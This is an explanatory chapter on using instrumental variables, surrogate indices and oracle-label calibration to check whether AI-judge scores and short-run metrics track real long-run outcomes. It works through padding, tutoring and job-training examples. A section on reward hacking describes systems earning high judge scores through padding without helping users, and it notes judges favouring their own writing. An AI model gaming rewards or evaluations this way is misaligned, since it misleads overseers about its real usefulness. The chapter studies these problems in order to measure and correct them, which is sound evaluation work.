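An AI judge's score has the same weakness as the HDL level. In the earlier example, an answer's quality Q and padding L determined both the score, S = Q + 0.5L, and the outcome, Y = Q − 0.2L. If a developer tests each update on a random half of users, the update satisfies relevance and independence, and the developer can calculate its ratio.

| Update | Change in S | Change in Y | Ratio |
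|---|---|---|---|
| A: better and longer answers | +3 | +0.2 | 0.07 |
| B: longer answers only | +2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| C: better answers only | +1 | +1 | 1 |

If the score had a single effect on the outcome, the three ratios would be equal. They differ because exclusion fails. Every update affects users through quality and padding, not through the judge's grade. Each ratio correctly describes the change in the outcome per point of score gained under its own update. It applies to another update only if that update changes quality and padding in the same proportion. For example, adding two units of quality and eight of padding raises S by 6 and Y by 0.4, which gives the same ratio as A.

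Pooling the updates makes matters worse. With three equally large experiments, two-stage least squares gives

(3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / (3² + 2² + 1²) = 0 / 14 = 0.

The developer would conclude that raising the score makes no difference to users, which is not true of any of the three updates.

The instruments work again if the developer can measure quality and padding separately and the updates affect users only through those two features. The developer needs at least as many instruments as features, and the instruments have to change the features in different proportions. Let *q* be the outcome gain from a unit of quality and *l* the gain from a unit of padding. Update C shows that q = 1, and update B shows that 4l = −0.8, so l = −0.2. Update A provides a check, since these values predict that it changes the outcome by 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2, which matches the observed change.

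### Testing whether the instruments agree

The **overidentification test** is based on that kind of check. Analysts can use it when they have more instruments than variables whose effects they want to estimate. If all the instruments are valid and each variable has the same effect on everyone, estimates based on different instruments should differ only by chance.

Suppose the developer knows only S and Y, and has measured each update's effect on Y with a standard error of 0.2. The pooled slope of zero predicts no change in Y from any update, so the errors are 0.2, −0.8 and 1. Dividing each error by the standard error, squaring the results and adding them gives 1 + 16 + 25 = 42. If one slope fit all three updates, this sum would exceed 6 only about 5% of the time, so the test clearly rejects a single effect of the score.

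With experiments one twenty-fifth the size, the standard errors would be 1 and the sum would be only 1.7, so the same updates would pass the test. Instruments can also agree because they share a fault. Three updates that add only padding would each have a ratio of −0.4, so they would also pass. The developer might then conclude that raising the score always hurts users, even though better answers would raise the score and help users.

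A failed test doesn't show which instrument is faulty, and there may not be a faulty one. An email might persuade some students to try the tutor, with an average gain of 5 marks, while a lecturer's recommendation persuades different students, with an average gain of 2. Both estimates could be right for the students each instrument persuaded.

Geneticists face all of these difficulties. Thomas and colleagues excluded eight variants whose effects on heart disease seemed too large for blood fats to explain. Even then, they attributed about 71% of the variation among the remaining estimates to real differences rather than chance. They also tried keeping only the HDL variants with no sign of an effect on other risk factors, but the strictest filter left six, too few for a reliable analysis.

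They also checked whether the line relating the variants' effects on blood fats to their effects on heart disease passes through zero. It should if the variants affect heart disease only through blood fats, because a variant that doesn't change blood fats would then have no effect on heart disease. For HDL, they found no significant departure from zero, but this check can detect effects through other paths only if they push mostly in one direction. If half the variants protect the heart by another path and half harm it, the line may still pass through zero.

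### Many small product experiments

Technology companies have many potential instruments because they run many A/B tests. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024), by Netflix researchers, gives the example of a streaming service that wants to know whether more viewing now makes people keep their subscriptions. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to stay, so the correlation between viewing and staying overstates what the service would gain by getting people to watch more. Past A/B tests changed viewing at random, so the service can use them as instruments.

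Most tests barely change what users do, however, and this creates another bias. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) credits Peysakhovich and Eckles (2018) with showing that adding more experiments does not remove this bias if each one stays small.

It could arise in a hypothetical writing app where each extra hour of use in the first week raises a user's later satisfaction by 0.2 points. Comparing heavier and lighter users gives an estimate of 0.8 points, because people with free time write more and are happier with the results. The company has tried hundreds of versions, each on 100 users. The versions' true effects on average use have a standard deviation of 0.1 hours. Use varies between individuals with a standard deviation of one hour, so chance alone shifts the average of 100 users by about 1/√100 =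 0.1 hours, as much as the versions do.

When a version happens to get users with a lot of free time, its average use and average satisfaction both rise. Two-stage least squares fits a line through these averages, and it can't separate chance differences between the groups of users from the effects of the versions.

| Source of variation between versions | Variance of S | Covariance of S and Y | Slope |
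|---|---|---|---|
| True effects of the versions | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Luck in which users they got | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| Both together | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

The estimate of 0.5 is halfway between the true effect and the confounded association. Adding a thousand more versions with 100 users each would not change any figure in the table. With 10,000 users per version, the variance due to luck would fall to 0.0001 and the estimate would fall to about 0.21.

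**Jackknife** and **cross-fold** estimators remove the bias without larger experiments. In the simplest form, the company randomly splits each version's users into two halves. It takes average use from one half and average satisfaction from the other:

estimate = Σ (S in half 1 × Y in half 2) / Σ (S in half 1 × S in half 2),

where the sums run over versions and each average is measured from the overall mean. An unusual number of people with free time in one half tells us nothing about the other half, so the contributions of luck cancel out over many versions. Only the true effects remain, and the estimate approaches 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. The original jackknife leaves out one user at a time, while the cross-fold version uses a few large groups. Bibaut and colleagues point out that a company then needs to keep only the group averages from each test, which makes the method cheap to run.

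The correction still works only if the versions change use enough. If they hardly change it, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate can swing wildly. Splitting the users doesn't fix violations of exclusion either. A version that changed use but also raised satisfaction by making the app faster would still give the company a misleading estimate. The 2023 paper allows for some effects that bypass use, provided that other short-run measures track them closely enough. It also assumes, roughly, that the benefit of extra use doesn't vary with users' unmeasured traits in a way related to how the versions change their use. The tutor update that gave extra exercises to the wrong pupils would break this assumption. When the assumptions hold, a company can use the fitted relation as a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run measures.

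### Changing the weights in a published scoring rule

A scoring rule can be the instrument when people know the rule and respond to it. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) considers a university that predicts applicants' college grades from their school grades and their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Applicants put effort into whatever the rule rewards. Their family backgrounds, which the university can't observe, affect both their applications and their later grades.

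The university randomly chooses the weights in its rule for each applicant, so they are independent of the applicant's background. The weights are relevant because they change what applicants work on. In the model, exclusion holds too, because the weights affect college grades only through the features the university measures.

With two features, the university has to find two effects. In an invented version, it observes the following average changes.

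| Change to the rule | Test score | School grade | College grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of weight on the test | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| One more unit of weight on school grades | +1 | +4 | +2 |

Let *t* be what one point on the test adds to the college grade, and *g* what one point of school grade adds. The rows give 2t + g = 0.5 and t + 4g = 2, so t = 0 and g = 0.5. Better school grades lead to better college grades, but a higher test score alone does not, so applicants who raise only their test score are gaming the rule.

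The test may still be worth keeping. A unit of weight on it raises college grades by 0.5, because some of the studying it prompts also improves school grades. Harris and colleagues show that a university that wants students to do as well as possible should choose its weights using the last column rather than *t* and *g*.

To test the method, the researchers used real records of 1,000 students to generate artificial applicants from advantaged and disadvantaged backgrounds, and set the SAT's effect on their college grades to zero. An ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised grades by about 0.05 grade points. The two-stage least squares estimate approached the correct value of zero over 5,000 rounds. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is not evidence about the real SAT, because the researchers chose the effect themselves.

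Harris and colleagues make the demanding assumptions that the rule and the causal effects are linear, and that applicants know the rule and respond rationally. They also acknowledge that some people may find random weights unfair. The university can vary the weights less, but the paper's error bound implies that halving the variance of the weights requires four times as many applicants for the same precision. A real university also sees college grades only for the students it admits, and its rule affects which students those are.

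The organisers of an AI leaderboard could try something similar by varying the published weights on accuracy and formatting between rounds. They would then need to measure how developers changed their systems and how users fared. But there are far fewer developers than university applicants, and developers may change many things that the leaderboard doesn't measure. If a greater weight on accuracy also led them to build slower systems, the delay would affect users and exclusion would fail. Harris and colleagues note that the rule is not a valid instrument in a related model where people can change unmeasured attributes that affect the outcome.

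### Instruments against reward hacking

Few published studies seem to use instrumental variables to evaluate language models. Causal work on reward hacking, in which a system earns high rewards without doing what people wanted, has often used other methods. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) identifies features inside a reward model that are associated with undeservedly high scores and adjusts for them as measured confounders. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a reward model under a constraint meant to stop its predictions from depending on features such as length.

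*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes using randomly assigned templates as an instrument. The templates would fix the format of a response independently of its content, and a developer would then use the ratio estimator to find the effect of response quality on people's true preferences. Fokoué has not tried this. The paper's one demonstration on reward hacking uses simulated data and a different method, double machine learning, which adjusts for measured variables. In that simulation, an ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 in the reward when its true effect is zero, and the adjustment reduces the weight to about zero.

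If the template used as the proposed instrument changes only the format, it fails relevance because it doesn't change quality. If it also changes quality, exclusion requires that the format itself not affect people's preferences, but some people do prefer a numbered list to a long paragraph. The formula also requires a measurement of people's true preferences, and ratings from people who are swayed by bold text would reintroduce the original bias.

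Randomly assigned templates would be more useful as an instrument for format itself. In the padding example, a template that removed four units of padding and left quality unchanged would lower the score by 2 and raise the outcome by 0.8. Dividing the change in outcome by the change in padding gives 0.8 / −4 = −0.2, so each unit of padding lowers the outcome by 0.2. A length correction cannot estimate this harm. The developer would have to measure outcomes for users who got each template, and the template would have to leave the useful content in place.

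## How can short-run measures predict a long-run outcome?

Instrumental variables still require the developer to measure the outcome, which may take months or years. A company that tests a new version of its AI tutor in October can't wait for the June exam before deciding whether to release it. But it has records of earlier pupils, including their exam marks, and it can observe the new experiment's pupils in their first few weeks. A **surrogate index** combines the two to predict the long-run outcome, and the company uses the predictions in place of the outcomes it hasn't seen yet. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and the conditions under which it works.

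### Predicting outcomes and comparing the predictions

Let S now stand for all the short-run measures together, and X for what the company knew about each user before the experiment. The analyst

1. uses the older data to learn E[Y | S, X], the average outcome of people with given short-run measures and a given background;
2. uses that relation to predict an outcome for everyone in the new experiment;
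3. subtracts the average prediction for the old version's users from the average prediction for the new version's users.

The older data don't have to include an experiment, and the experiment doesn't have to include the outcome.

Suppose the tutoring company records practice sessions per week and the score on a quiz after four weeks, and also knows each pupil's mark from the year before. A regression on last year's pupils gives

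predicted exam mark = 10 + 1 × sessions + 0.4 × quiz score + 0.4 × previous mark.

A pupil who does five sessions a week, scores 60 on the quiz and got 55 the year before has a predicted mark of 10 + 5 + 24 + 22 = 61. If the new version adds one session a week and two quiz points on average, its estimated effect on the exam is 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 marks. Without the index, the company would have to judge for itself how much an extra session matters compared with an extra quiz point.

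### Three assumptions and how an update can break them

| Assumption | What it requires | A change to the tutor that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | Among pupils with the same X, who gets the new version is unrelated to how well they would do | The company gives the update to pupils who ask for it, and keen pupils ask more often |
| Surrogacy | In the experiment, pupils with the same S and X do equally well on average with either version | The update gives away solutions, so pupils stop struggling with hard problems, but they take the quiz with the tutor open and their scores hold up |
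| Comparability | Pupils with the same S and X do equally well on average in the older data and in the experiment | Before the experiment, the company moved everyone to a stronger model that solves pasted-in exercises, so a session now involves less practice |

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. The second is Prentice's first criterion, applied to a set of measures instead of one. The company cannot test the second or third with these two datasets, because it does not know both the version and the exam mark for any pupil. In the last row, if the stronger model cut the value of a session from 1 mark to 0.2, the update's true effect would be 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 mark, but the index would still give 1.8.

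Athey and colleagues also derive how large the error is when an assumption fails. Suppose half the pupils get each version, and let e(S) be the share of pupils with short-run measures S who had the new one. Leaving X aside, if only surrogacy fails, the true effect differs from the estimate by the average of

4e(S)[1 − e(S)] × (outcome gap between the versions at S).

If only comparability fails, it differs by the average of

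4[e(S) − ½] × (outcome gap between the experiment and the older data at S).

Most updates barely change what users do in the first weeks, so e(S) stays close to one half. If it stays between 0.45 and 0.55, the first multiplier is at least 0.99 and the second is between -0.2 and 0.2. The index then misses almost all of a two-mark harm that bypasses the short-run measures, while prediction errors of two marks shift the estimate by at most 0.4 marks. A shift of 0.4 marks can still matter if the update's effect is about that size.

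### Nine years of job-training results from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249.

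The researchers set these long-run results aside and tried to recover them. Their older data came from 13,725 people in the GAIN trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored which of those people had been in the programme. The short-run measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate by assuming that the average effect so far would last.

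| Quarters of data | Employment, naive (points) | Employment, index (points) | Earnings, naive | Earnings, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | $261 | $155 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | $354 | $249 |
| Trial result over all 36 | 6.4 | 6.4 | $249 | $249 |

The naive estimate is far too high after six quarters because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index does better because people in the other counties who had a job early on did not always keep it, and the regression accounts for this. The six-quarter index has a standard error of 0.6 points, half that of the trial result, because it leaves out variation in later employment that the short-run measures don't predict.

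This tested comparability in one respect, because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other counties put more weight on training. But the older data came from trials of the same programme in the same state. A company that uses last year's customers to predict the effect of a feature nobody has used before has much weaker evidence for its prediction. The 36-quarter average also includes the six quarters used to predict it.

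A researcher who did not know the long-run result would also have had trouble choosing when to stop, because after four quarters the index gave 4.7 points and was still rising. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a "library" of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that the next evaluation of a job-training programme can use them.

### Two tests against results that came in later

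Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the method at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. The tests compared 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. The researchers used the first 14 days of a daily metric, which they do not name, to predict each member's average on that metric over 63 days. They then checked whether the index and the actual 63-day result led to the same conclusion: a significant gain, a significant loss or neither.

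The two agreed about 95% of the time, but most versions made no clear difference, so agreement was easy. According to the paper, 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so an analyst who always answered "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. (The paper also puts the share of non-significant index results at 86.5%. The gap between those two shares implies disagreement in at least 7.5% of cases, so the figure of 95% looks slightly too high.)

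The results for launches are more informative. The index identified 65% of the versions that had a significant gain after 63 days (its recall), and 79% of the versions it identified had such a gain (its precision). None of the versions it identified for launch turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements with two-week tests as it does with two-month tests, and argue that the shorter tests would free up more than enough capacity. That calculation assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the present ones. The test of the index was also fairly easy, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

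*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) uses an index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, 806 paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The researchers predicted long-run revenue from six months of payments and the number of articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website. They used the predictions to write a rule for who should get the discount. After 18 months, they wrote a second rule based on the actual revenue over that period.

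The two rules treated 72% of subscribers the same way. The rule based on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The difference is not statistically significant, but it could still be sizeable, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Rules based on short-run revenue alone did not detectably beat giving no discounts. An index built on the first month alone also did poorly, because the discount was still running and subscribers had not yet reacted to the price going back up.

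Targeting requires a less accurate index than estimation does. To decide who gets a discount, the newspaper needs to know only whether the discount would raise or lower revenue from each kind of subscriber. An index that doubled every effect would lead to the same rule. The study's reported gain of $4–5 million over three years is a projection from the index, not money the newspaper had counted.

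### What more measures can repair

Adding short-run measures helps when a single one misses a path to the outcome. Athey and colleagues use the example of ad clicks as a surrogate for purchases. If older ads were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy. A clickbait ad gets clicks without creating interest in the product, so an index based on clicks would predict too many sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reveal much of the problem. Extra measures can also reduce noise, as when a school uses both a written and an oral exam to measure the same skill.

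Adding more short-run measures helps much less when a hidden cause affects both those measures and the long-run outcome. Bibaut and colleagues point out that the measures can then fail as surrogates even if an update affects the outcome only through them. Suppose half of all pupils are motivated. With the old tutor, three quarters of the motivated pupils do six sessions a week and the rest do four, while one quarter of the unmotivated pupils do six and the rest do four. Each weekly session adds half a mark to the exam result, and motivation separately adds four marks. Pupils who do six sessions then score three marks more on average than those who do four, one because of the extra sessions and two because more of them are motivated.

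An update gets every pupil to do two more sessions. The true gain is one mark, but the index predicts three. As with the antiarrhythmic drug, the update has changed which people have a given surrogate value. The company could add minutes of use, logins and messages sent to the index, but if motivated pupils score higher on all of these too, the predicted gain may still include a difference in marks that is due to motivation.

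### Using proxies for the hidden cause

In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) try to remove this bias with two more measures that reflect the hidden cause in different ways. For the tutor, the first could be a motivation questionnaire from before the course, on which motivated pupils score two points higher on average. The second could be whether a pupil returned an optional feedback form. The company needs the questionnaire in both datasets but the form only in the older one.

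Suppose among earlier pupils who did the same number of sessions, those who returned the form scored 1 mark higher on the exam and 0.5 points higher on the questionnaire. Returning a form doesn't improve anyone's mark, so the difference must come from motivation, and each extra questionnaire point reflects motivation worth 1 / 0.5 = 2 marks. Pupils who did six sessions scored 3 marks higher on the exam and 1 point higher on the questionnaire than those who did four. Motivation accounts for 2 of those 3 marks, which leaves 1 mark as the effect of the two extra sessions, the correct answer.

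Adding the questionnaire to the ordinary index would not remove all the bias, because the answers are noisy. If half the variation in questionnaire scores among pupils with the same number of sessions were noise, the regression coefficient would be one mark per point instead of two, and the adjustment would remove only half the bias. The analyst can use the form to work out how much to correct for the noise.

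In general, Hung and Chen look for a function h of the first proxy W, the surrogates and the background variables that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

in the older data, where Z is the second proxy. In the example, h = 50 + 0.5 × sessions + 2 × questionnaire score. The analyst then uses h to predict outcomes in the experiment and compares the two groups as before.

The method replaces the assumption that there is no hidden common cause with several others:

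- The first proxy must not respond to the update, affect the surrogates or be linked to the second proxy except through the hidden cause and the background variables.
- The second proxy must have no connection with the outcome once the surrogates, the background variables and the hidden cause are fixed.
- Both must carry enough information about the hidden cause, and the first must reflect it in the same way in both datasets.
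- The update must still have no effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogates.

Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. They used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict the programme's effect on weekly earnings in the fourth year.

| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
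|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Ordinary index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Ordinary index with both proxies added | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Proximal index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The proximal estimate is close to the trial's, but its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32, so the close match could be partly luck. The proxies are also debatable. The first, a high-school equivalency certificate, may itself help people find work in the second and third years, and the second, having English as a mother tongue, may affect pay directly. The two samples were comparable because the researchers made them by splitting one trial at random, but a company couldn't be sure that its own samples were comparable.

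### Updates that stay in place

The discount at the *Globe* ended after eight weeks, but a product update usually stays in place. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, show that the ordinary index doesn't suit lasting changes. Last year's pupils kept using the old tutor after the fourth week, so the index predicts how pupils would do if they used the new version for four weeks and then went back to the old one. It leaves out the effect of using the new version from November to June.

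Huang and colleagues instead predict each period from the one before, using users' characteristics, their latest short-run measures and the version they are on. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts. It still assumes that each period's measures capture everything in the past that matters for the future. That assumption would be hard to defend for a tutor that slowly makes pupils dependent on it.

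### What companies do in practice

In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem is to use a seven-day test to predict how a change in a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. They mention that chatbots may pose a similar problem, but the evidence comes mainly from social media, search, streaming and shopping.

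Participants said that elaborate indices often predict no better than an "autosurrogate", which is the short-run effect on the outcome itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. At Pinterest, for example, a test of notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. That gives a conversion factor of 2.5 / 7 = 0.36, so for a similar test with a short-run gain of 4%, the predicted long-run gain would be about 1.4%. The method is less useful for rare events, such as holiday bookings, and for radical changes to a product.

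The participants had several reasons to distrust indices learned from ordinary user data. Hidden causes, such as free time, can affect both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome. Managers want to know why an index moved, which is hard to work out from a model with dozens of inputs. The confidence intervals are narrow but don't allow for bias, so a precise estimate that later proves wrong can destroy trust in the method. Teams can also game the index. If engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60, a team can raise the index by sending everyone a notification on day 7, but then day 7 engagement no longer predicts day 60 engagement as it did before.

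Even so, two organisations reported that decisions based on such indices usually matched decisions based on long-run results. Most participants preferred to learn the index from past experiments, but few companies have enough long experiments to do so. Participants also agreed that an index learned from notification tests may be badly wrong for ranking tests.

Participants thought that effects seldom change sign over time, but Sigerson and colleagues note that there is little systematic public evidence and that companies tend to stop tests with very good or very bad early results. The known reversals often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active on most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time in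 the first three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group. These cases matter for AI developers because an update that makes answers more pleasing but less sound is more like Facebook's change than like a new notification badge.

### Whose long-run outcome?

A surrogate index predicts only the outcome the analyst chose. The two job-training studies predict employment and earnings, which are objective and matter to participants but don't show whether people liked their jobs. Daily users and watch time measure retention and engagement, and the unnamed Netflix metric may too. The newspaper study predicts revenue, which can conflict with readers' interests. A discount benefits a subscriber who would have stayed anyway, but it costs the newspaper money, so a rule that maximises revenue withholds it.

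Companies predict retention and revenue partly because they already record them for everyone. To predict welfare, the tutoring company could test the unaided skill of a random sample of last year's users, including those who quit, and use the results as Y. It would need short-run measures that can detect the harms it worries about, so it might give pupils a quiz to take without the tutor. It would also have to repeat the skill test after major changes to the tutor, because each change could break comparability.

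## Can an AI judge be calibrated against the outcome that matters?

A surrogate index predicts a late outcome from what users do in their first weeks. A developer can use an AI judge's grades similarly, by measuring the real outcome for a small sample of answers and learning what outcome usually goes with each grade. Statisticians call this calibration, and they call the expensive measurements **oracle labels** because the method treats them as the truth. An oracle label might be an expert's verdict on an answer, or the result of a follow-up call asking whether a customer's problem went away.

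### Turning grades into predicted outcomes

Causal Judge Evaluation, the method that Landesberg and Narayan propose, has four steps:

1. Collect oracle labels for a random sample of the current system's answers.
2. Fit a map from grade to label that never falls as the grade rises.
3. Let the judge grade thousands of answers from each new system, convert the grades with the map and average the results.
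4. Collect a few labels for each new system and test whether the map's predictions are right on average.

The second step uses **isotonic regression**. Suppose a developer labels 50 answers at each grade and finds that 30% of those graded 5 solved the user's problem, 50% of those graded 6, 44% of those graded 7 and 70% of those graded 8. The dip at 7 is probably noise, so the method merges grades 6 and 7 and assigns both 47%. If a new system gets a 5 on 10% of its answers, a 6 or 7 on 50% and an 8 on 40%, its predicted success rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.5 × 47% + 0.4 × 70% = 54.5%.

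The fourth step checks the **mean residual**, which is the average of label minus prediction. If the map predicts that a labelled sample of the new system's answers will solve 54.5% of problems and they solve 45%, the mean residual is −9.5 points. Landesberg and Narayan advise the developer to then refit the map for that system or make no claim about its level of quality. The test is weaker than Prentice's first criterion because errors on different answers can cancel out. For example, a map that overrates answers to novices and underrates answers to experts by the same amount would pass.

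A system can also pass because the developer collected too few labels. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 for each system. If residuals have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 labels give a standard error of 2 points. The test would then miss a 2-point bias about five times in six, and many updates have effects no larger than 2 points.

### A benchmark with GPT-5 as the oracle

Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered each prompt: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a system deliberately set up to give unhelpful, confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the oracle labels.

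With labels for 5% of the prompts, or about 250, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the same order as GPT-5's own scores. The average across all the sample sizes and label shares tested was 94%, compared with 91% for the raw grades. A map based on the grade alone raised agreement only to 92%. An increasing map can't change a ranking much, since a system with generally higher grades also gets generally higher predictions. Most of the improvement came from adding the length of the answer to the map.

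Calibration helped more with estimating how good each system was. Raw grades were typically off by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and calibrated grades by 2 or 3. With thousands of grades, a confidence interval around the raw average is very narrow but centred on the wrong value.

| How the 95% interval was calculated | Share of intervals containing GPT-5's average |
|---|---|
| From raw grades | 0% |
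| From calibrated grades, as if the map were exact | 15–52% |
| Allowing for uncertainty in the map | 70–89% |
| Refitting the map on resampled data and correcting for its average error | about 95% |

These figures leave out the unhelpful system, whose quality the map overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The residual test flagged this error, though an error that large is easy to catch. In a separate experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, and the calibrated grades were still too high by 0.065 on average. The residual test flagged that error too.

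The study shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either tracks users' welfare, because the data include no user outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the oracle's scores match what the people concerned value, and treat the choice of oracle as a separate question. If GPT-5 shares some of GPT-4.1-nano's biases, calibration will preserve them and the residual test will not detect them.

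### Calibrating the quality and padding example

Calibrating on the score alone can overstate a gain. In the earlier example, the score is S = Q + 0.5L and the outcome is Y = Q − 0.2L. A regression of outcome on score among the old system's answers had a slope of 0.92. Update A raises the score by 3, so this calibration predicts an outcome gain of 2.75, but the true gain is 0.2.

If the developer adds length to the regression, it recovers

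Y = S − 0.7L,

since Q + 0.5L − 0.7L = Q − 0.2L. The prediction for update A is now 3 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, which is correct. A length correction like AlpacaEval's would subtract only 0.5L, the points that the judge awards for padding. The oracle labels also reveal the 0.2 that each unit of padding costs the user.

In the last column of the next table, labels from a stronger judge replace users' outcomes. These labels equal Q + 0.2L, so they also reward padding, but less than the cheap judge's scores do.

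| Update | True change in outcome | Predicted from score | Predicted from score and length | Same, with the stronger judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better and longer answers | +0.2 | +2.75 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| B: longer answers only | −0.8 | +1.84 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| C: better answers only | +1 | +0.92 | +1 | +1 |

With just 50 labels, the residual test would reject the map based on the score alone, because its mean residual for update A is 0.2 − 2.75 = −2.55 and the standard error would be about 0.1. But in the last column the stronger judge's labels match the predictions exactly, so every update passes the test, including one that harms users.

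Real outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 2 and the developer has 250 labels. The predicted gain for update A then has a standard error of about 0.5, more than twice the true gain. The error is this large because the update adds four units of padding, while padding among the old answers has a standard deviation of only one, so the regression has to extrapolate far beyond most of its data. Isotonic regression also extrapolates poorly, because its prediction stays flat above the highest labelled score. In both cases the developer needs labels for some answers that resemble the new system's.

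Like AlpacaEval's correction, a map learned from padded answers would also penalise an update that adds useful worked examples.

### A judge that is harsher on one version

When a judge only passes or fails answers, its accuracy depends on its sensitivity, the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails. Schultzberg shows how these affect the measured change in the pass rate:

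measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change + b,

b = (change in sensitivity) × p − (change in specificity) × (1 − p),

where *p* is the new version's share of good answers, and the first line uses the judge's accuracy on the old version. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, b is zero. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gain of 2 points then appears as 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points. The developer can divide by 0.85 to recover the true gain.

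The formula explains Schultzberg's earlier example, in which a two-point gain looked like a small loss. The judge was three points less sensitive to the new version, and 65% of that version's answers were good, so b = −0.03 × 0.65, or −1.95 points. The measured change was therefore 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points.

Adding test items does not change b, and it makes the measured change more likely to have the wrong sign. The measured change is negative about 55% of the time with 1,000 items for each version and about 87% of the time with 100,000. If the developer knows only that each of the judge's two accuracy rates differs by at most three points between versions, a measured change of −0.25 is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2. Schultzberg recommends having people label answers from both versions to measure the judge's accuracy on each. He cites studies in which language models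 favoured their own writing, so a developer who replaces the underlying model needs such labels.

A calibrated map can also be wrong when the judge is equally accurate on both versions. When 63% of the old version's answers are good, about 97% of the answers that the judge passes are good, and so are 15% of those it fails. Suppose a new version raises the share of good answers to 80%. The judge passes 73% of them, and the map predicts that 0.73 × 97 + 0.27 × 15, or about 75%, are good. The estimated gain is therefore 12 points, when the true gain is 17. The error arises because 30% of the answers that the judge now fails are good, not 15%. Dividing the change in the pass rate by 0.85 gives the correct 17 points.

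Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem in data on people's preferences between pairs of answers. One of the two possible verdicts was right in about half of the test pairs. When they changed that verdict's share in the calibration sample to 30% or 70%, the calibrated estimates were wrong by about 14 points, while the correction for pass/fail errors stayed nearly unbiased. When the shares matched, calibrated scores gave confidence intervals about nine times narrower than the correction did. A developer who expects a large change in quality therefore has a reason to prefer the correction, despite its wider intervals, or to collect labels for the new version.

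### Combining predictions with a few true outcomes

Labels from the new version can do more than test a map. They can correct its estimate directly:

estimate = average prediction for all answers + average of (label − prediction) for the labelled answers.

The harsh judge above provides an example, with its pass or fail verdicts as the predictions.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, all answers | 58.55% | 58.30% |
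| Share good minus share passed, labelled answers | +4.45 | +6.70 |
| Corrected share of good answers | 63.00% | 65.00% |

The correction restores the two-point gain without assuming that the judge is a valid surrogate or is equally accurate on both versions. The second row removes any error that the verdicts introduce in the first.

The judge still has to be reasonably good to be useful. If the developer labels 4,000 answers from each version and the judge grades far more, the corrected gain has a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 points from the labels alone. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed for the same precision by more than half, but detecting a two-point gain still takes thousands of labels.

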